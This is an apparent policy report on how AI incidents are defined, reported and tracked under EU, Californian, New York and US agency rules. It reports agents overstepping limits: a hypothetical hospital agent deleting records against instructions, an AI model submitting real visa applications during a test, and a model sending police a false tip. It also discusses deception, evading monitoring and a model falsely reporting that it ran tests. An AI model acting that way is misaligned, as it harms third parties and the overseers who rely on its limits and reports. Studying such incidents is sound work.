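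Suppose an AI agent at a hospital deletes the appointment records against instructions. The provider probably has nothing to report if a backup restores them within minutes, but the same deletion is a serious incident if the backup fails and patients miss urgent treatment. Judging events by their harm is a reasonable way to decide which ones need an urgent response, but a regulator who receives reports only of serious incidents will learn about the behaviour after it has hurt someone.

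### California, New York and the federal agencies

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. An AI system that evades its developer's controls may trigger neither rule.

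California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. Developers of the most capable models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The fourth is behavioural and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to give the cause.

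The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader behavioural rule. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, though with a 72-hour reporting deadline. It applies from January 2027.

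In October 2026 the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further in voluntary guidance on training "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set on the task or weaken the operator's oversight. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

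An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If someone hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies don't treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. An investigator may need the full trace to apply this rule, as with Cisco's distinction between goal drift and goal hijacking. The definition also covers "implicit" limits, and two investigators could easily disagree about whether an operator who never mentioned a website had implicitly put it out of bounds.

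*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) proposes 29 criteria that countries could share, seven of them mandatory. They include the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the system's task. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm.

| Scheme | Status | What makes an event reportable | Does the report cover behaviour? | Does it cover cause? |
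| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious harm or a serious cyber breach | Yes, mainly in later reports | Yes, in later reports |
| EU Article 73 | Mandatory but postponed | Serious harm | Not as a separate category | The link between the system and the harm, then an investigation |
| California's SB 53 | Mandatory | Mostly serious harm, plus one kind of deception | In a short description | No |
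| New York's RAISE Act | Mandatory from 2027 | Close to California's | In a short description | No |
| US agencies' practices | Voluntary | Uninstructed actions that break an operator's limits | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| OECD framework | Proposed common standard | Harm | Mostly in free text | No separate behavioural cause |

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case that shows how much the starting point matters. During tests in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

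Nobody was hurt, no data leaked and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer, so the EU and state rules probably wouldn't require a report. The case looks like a control incident under the federal definition. Officials who want to hear about such cases before one causes harm need a rule based on behaviour.

The drawback is that agents overstep small limits all the time, so a rule that covered every case would send officials more reports than they could handle. The federal definition includes the word "significant" to prevent this, but the agencies leave severity scores to future work. Until those scores exist, two companies with identical agents could report very different numbers of incidents.

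### What public trackers record

Policymakers who don't receive companies' reports can use public trackers. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm in 13 categories, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. Each category has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the categories come from a scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

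The tracker is useful for questions about damage, such as whether severe financial losses are becoming more common among reported cases. But it is easy to misread because the 13 counts overlap and "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. A count of every incident with a rating for physical harm, for example, would include incidents with no reported physical harm.

Policymakers also can't tell from a harm rating what fix is needed. An agent that pays a fraudulent invoice and a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy can both cause moderate financial loss. A bank might prevent the first by requiring approval for new payees, but that wouldn't prevent the second. The tracker has other views, including by risk area, purpose and whether the AI or a person was responsible, but none lists what systems did. The OECD's incidents monitor likewise has filters for harm,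 industry, task and autonomy, but none for behaviour.

MIT reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only if the experts agree well, and an article with the details is not yet out. Beesetty's work on maths failures is a reason for caution, because its model rater agreed closely with people on whether answers were right but hardly at all on how they had gone wrong.

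### What voluntary reports and the press leave out

A tracker can only rate failures that someone has reported. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and experts, who mostly learn of failures from the press. The press doesn't cover agents' mistakes that companies fix quietly, or failures that nobody recognises, so the database is likely to miss them.

Some of the failures missing from AI incident databases may be large. In August 2024, share prices plunged in Japan and the United States, and the International Monetary Fund linked the fall to algorithmic trading. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok note in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the AI incident database did not include the episode. They argue that databases built from news and crowdsourcing systematically miss failures in capital markets, where the systems are opaque and the damage appears as a price movement.

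Charting failures by the date they were disclosed can also mislead officials. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Such a chart would show this case and the visa applications as a burst of failures in October, although they happened between May and August.

Changes in reporting can also hide changes in behaviour. Suppose that agents overstep their limits 200 times in one year and companies report 20% of the cases, which gives 40 reports. The next year there are only 150 cases, but a new rule raises the reporting rate to 40%, which gives 60 reports. A minister who saw only the reports would think the problem had grown by 50%, although the number of cases had fallen by 25%.

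Mandatory reporting would help with this, and CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends adding it to voluntary reporting, with an independent body to receive the reports. Companies would still decide how candid to be. Hoefer notes that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice.

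Some companies may report more than they have to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one such case under the AI Act, though this is a consultancy's account and not an official confirmation.

### Four incidents out of 307

Securities filings look like a better source, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how much information about AI incidents these filings contain. Of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, they matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

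| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reports only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Generic language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents from the last two rows and found none. The miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, so there may be a few more disclosures than the table shows, but not plausibly enough to change the main result.

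The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow disclosed charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors disclosed a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content were in those rows, nor were any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

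These results don't show that companies broke the law. Securities rules require disclosure of what would matter to a reasonable investor, and a chatbot's false statement about one person rarely affects the accounts of a company like Alphabet. The study also left out earnings calls, press releases and company websites. Its 307 incidents aren't a sample of all AI failures, because each had to reach the press and involve an identifiable listed company. That excluded private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

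The generic language matters more to policymakers. A passage counted as generic if it named the class of technology or the class of harm in the incident. For example, if a company's chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, a sentence in the company's next annual report that generative AI "may produce inaccurate results" would count, even if the previous year's report had the same sentence. Of the 278 incidents with generic language, only 84 had passages that matched both the technology and the harm.

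Such a sentence is a forecast, so readers can't learn from it whether the failure has happened, how often, or what the system did. Large technology companies also write long risk sections that cover many technologies and harms, so a partial match may mean very little.

Companies can therefore discuss AI risk more without becoming more open about failures. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Chincholikar and Chawla found no rise over time in the share of incidents with a specific disclosure or a related legal disclosure, although with seven cases only a very strong trend would be visible.

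Their study also shows, as failure taxonomies do, that a good average can hide an unreliable category. A second coder checked 68 of the incidents, and agreement was good overall (kappa 0.73) but about chance level for the legal-consequence category (−0.02). The second coder put the three cases in that category under three different headings, and the researchers later moved one of them to the first row. They sensibly use only the first row to measure specific disclosure.

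*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes the main proposal for improving the filings. It recommends that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, define material AI incidents, with examples such as systematic model failures and major service outages. "Systematic model failure" would need a much more precise definition for companies to apply it consistently. Even then, the filings would tell investors about failures that cost a lot of money, while safety officials also need to know about inexpensive failures that could recur where they would do more harm.

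### Words that imply a mind

The names of failure categories can affect what an official thinks happened. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things that aren't there. "Deception" suggests an intention to mislead, and "scheming" suggests a secret plan.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking cases, such as a chimpanzee that seemed to invent a phrase for a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of its signs followed prompts from its trainers. The researchers had expected language, relied on anecdotes and lacked the comparisons that would have revealed the prompting.

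Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming. Researchers sometimes build a scenario that pushes a model towards a bad act, describe the most striking transcript in terms of what the model "wanted", and leave out a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the evidence is often too weak to justify the word "scheming", though they don't claim that scheming is impossible or that AI systems are harmless.

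Defenders of these words can reply that a category needs only an observable test. The EU's Code defines deception this way, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". A rater can apply most of this definition without deciding whether a model has intentions.

But a definition that leaves out motive may cover too much. Suppose a chatbot always gives last year's tax threshold because its training data is old. It systematically produces false beliefs, yet few people would call it deceptive, and the fix is newer data. A test with a control condition is better at separating deception from this kind of error. Researchers could ask a model 100 questions about its own work when a false answer would earn it a higher score, then ask the same 100 when it would not.

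| | False answers when lying pays | False answers when it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model E | 30 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Model F | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Model E is unreliable. Model F gives false answers mainly when they are advantageous, which justifies a stronger word than "unreliable" and a different fix. The test still doesn't show that model F has beliefs or a plan, but a minister can act on the result without settling that question.

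This answers Summerfield and colleagues where researchers have run such a test. It doesn't help with a single incident, which usually has no control condition, and it doesn't determine how readers interpret the word. Few people who see "scheming" in a headline will look up the definition. Townsend (2026) covers the October guidance under the headline *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, although the agencies had written "uninstructed actions". "Rogue" suggests rebellion, but the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness someone left by mistake.

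The Code uses quotation marks inconsistently in its list of model tendencies, putting them around "hallucinate", "power-seeking" and "colluding" but not "deceive" or "lawlessness". "Lawlessness" works well without them because the Code defines it by comparing the model's conduct with the legal duties of a person in the same position, which an investigator can check without knowing what the model intended.

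Neutral words can also mislead. "Uninstructed action" could describe a typing error or an attack on a hospital, and a busy reader may assume it means a typing error. Describing the specific act avoids both problems. "The model told its operator that it had run the tests, and the log shows no tests" is more alarming than "inaccurate output" but is a weaker claim than "the model lied". Anthropic made a similar choice when it replaced "motivated reasoning" with "biased reasoning" in its account of the Claude incidents.

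### Is there evidence that officials decide better?

No published study appears to have tested whether failure categories change what officials understand or decide. The available evidence shows only that officials want shared terms and have started to use them.

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May 2026 whose agenda included definitions and a taxonomy of AI incidents. According to NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the organisers planned separate work on cyberattacks on AI systems and on misuse or malfunction that threatens national security or public safety. By November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed harm from "unintended actions" as a distinct concern. The October definition of a control incident is the clearest case of officials adopting a behavioural category.

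It is much harder to tell whether the category influenced any decision. On 9 October, Anthropic revealed the visa applications and other unintended actions, and the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents the same day. The agencies published their practices a week later. The events alone may have prompted the demand. Security experts would also recommend some of the practices, such as limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, without any new category.

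A survey of businesses gives a rough idea of how often incidents lead to change. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that four in five of 3,221 executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% reported changing their AI policy in response. The executives worked for large employers in Europe and the Middle East, not for governments, and the survey didn't cover how anyone had classified the incidents. The closest study of categories, the one with practitioners at Apple, didn't involve officials either.

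Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could choose an incident whose cause investigators had established by rerunning it, then give 340 officials a report on it. Half would read about the subject and the harm, and half would also see the failure category. Each official would then choose from a list the rule they thought most likely to prevent a repeat. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 50% to 65%.

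The experiment should include an incident whose category could mislead officials, as might happen if they grouped the PocketOS deletion with Replit's. Categories made some AI models worse at judging whether a run had succeeded, and they could also make officials overconfident.

California may soon provide evidence from practice. From January 2027, its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year of the incidents reported to it. If the office sorts them by behaviour, researchers could check whether lawmakers cite those categories and whether later rules address them.

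### A sample summary for a minister

Until someone runs such a test, the best argument for including behaviour in a briefing is that leaving it out can hide the decision policymakers need to make. A summary of the visa case based on harm would mention 20 incomplete applications, none of them processed, and no damage, so a minister would reasonably turn to other matters. A summary based on the headlines might describe a rogue AI that tried to enter the country, and the minister would ask the wrong questions.

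The version below uses Hoefer's account. An official would need Anthropic's records to complete the fourth and fifth rows.

| **AI model submitted real visa applications during a test** | |
| --- | --- |
| What the system did | An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's live website in May and August 2026. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. |
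| Harm | None reported. The department processed none of the applications and says its systems were not compromised. |
| Known causes | The practice form failed to load, and the model could reach the live website. Without that access, it could not have submitted the applications. |
| Possible causes | The instructions may not have ruled out the live website. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when a test was broken. |
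| Still to establish | Whether the model's reasoning referred to the form as real. How many similar tests ended without a live submission. Whether other companies' models do the same. |
| Confidence | High that the submissions happened, since the developer reported them and the department responded. Low on why the model continued after the practice form failed. |
| Similar case | Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Investigators have not shown that the two cases share a cause. |
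| Decision needed | Should developers have to block access to live government websites when they test AI agents? |
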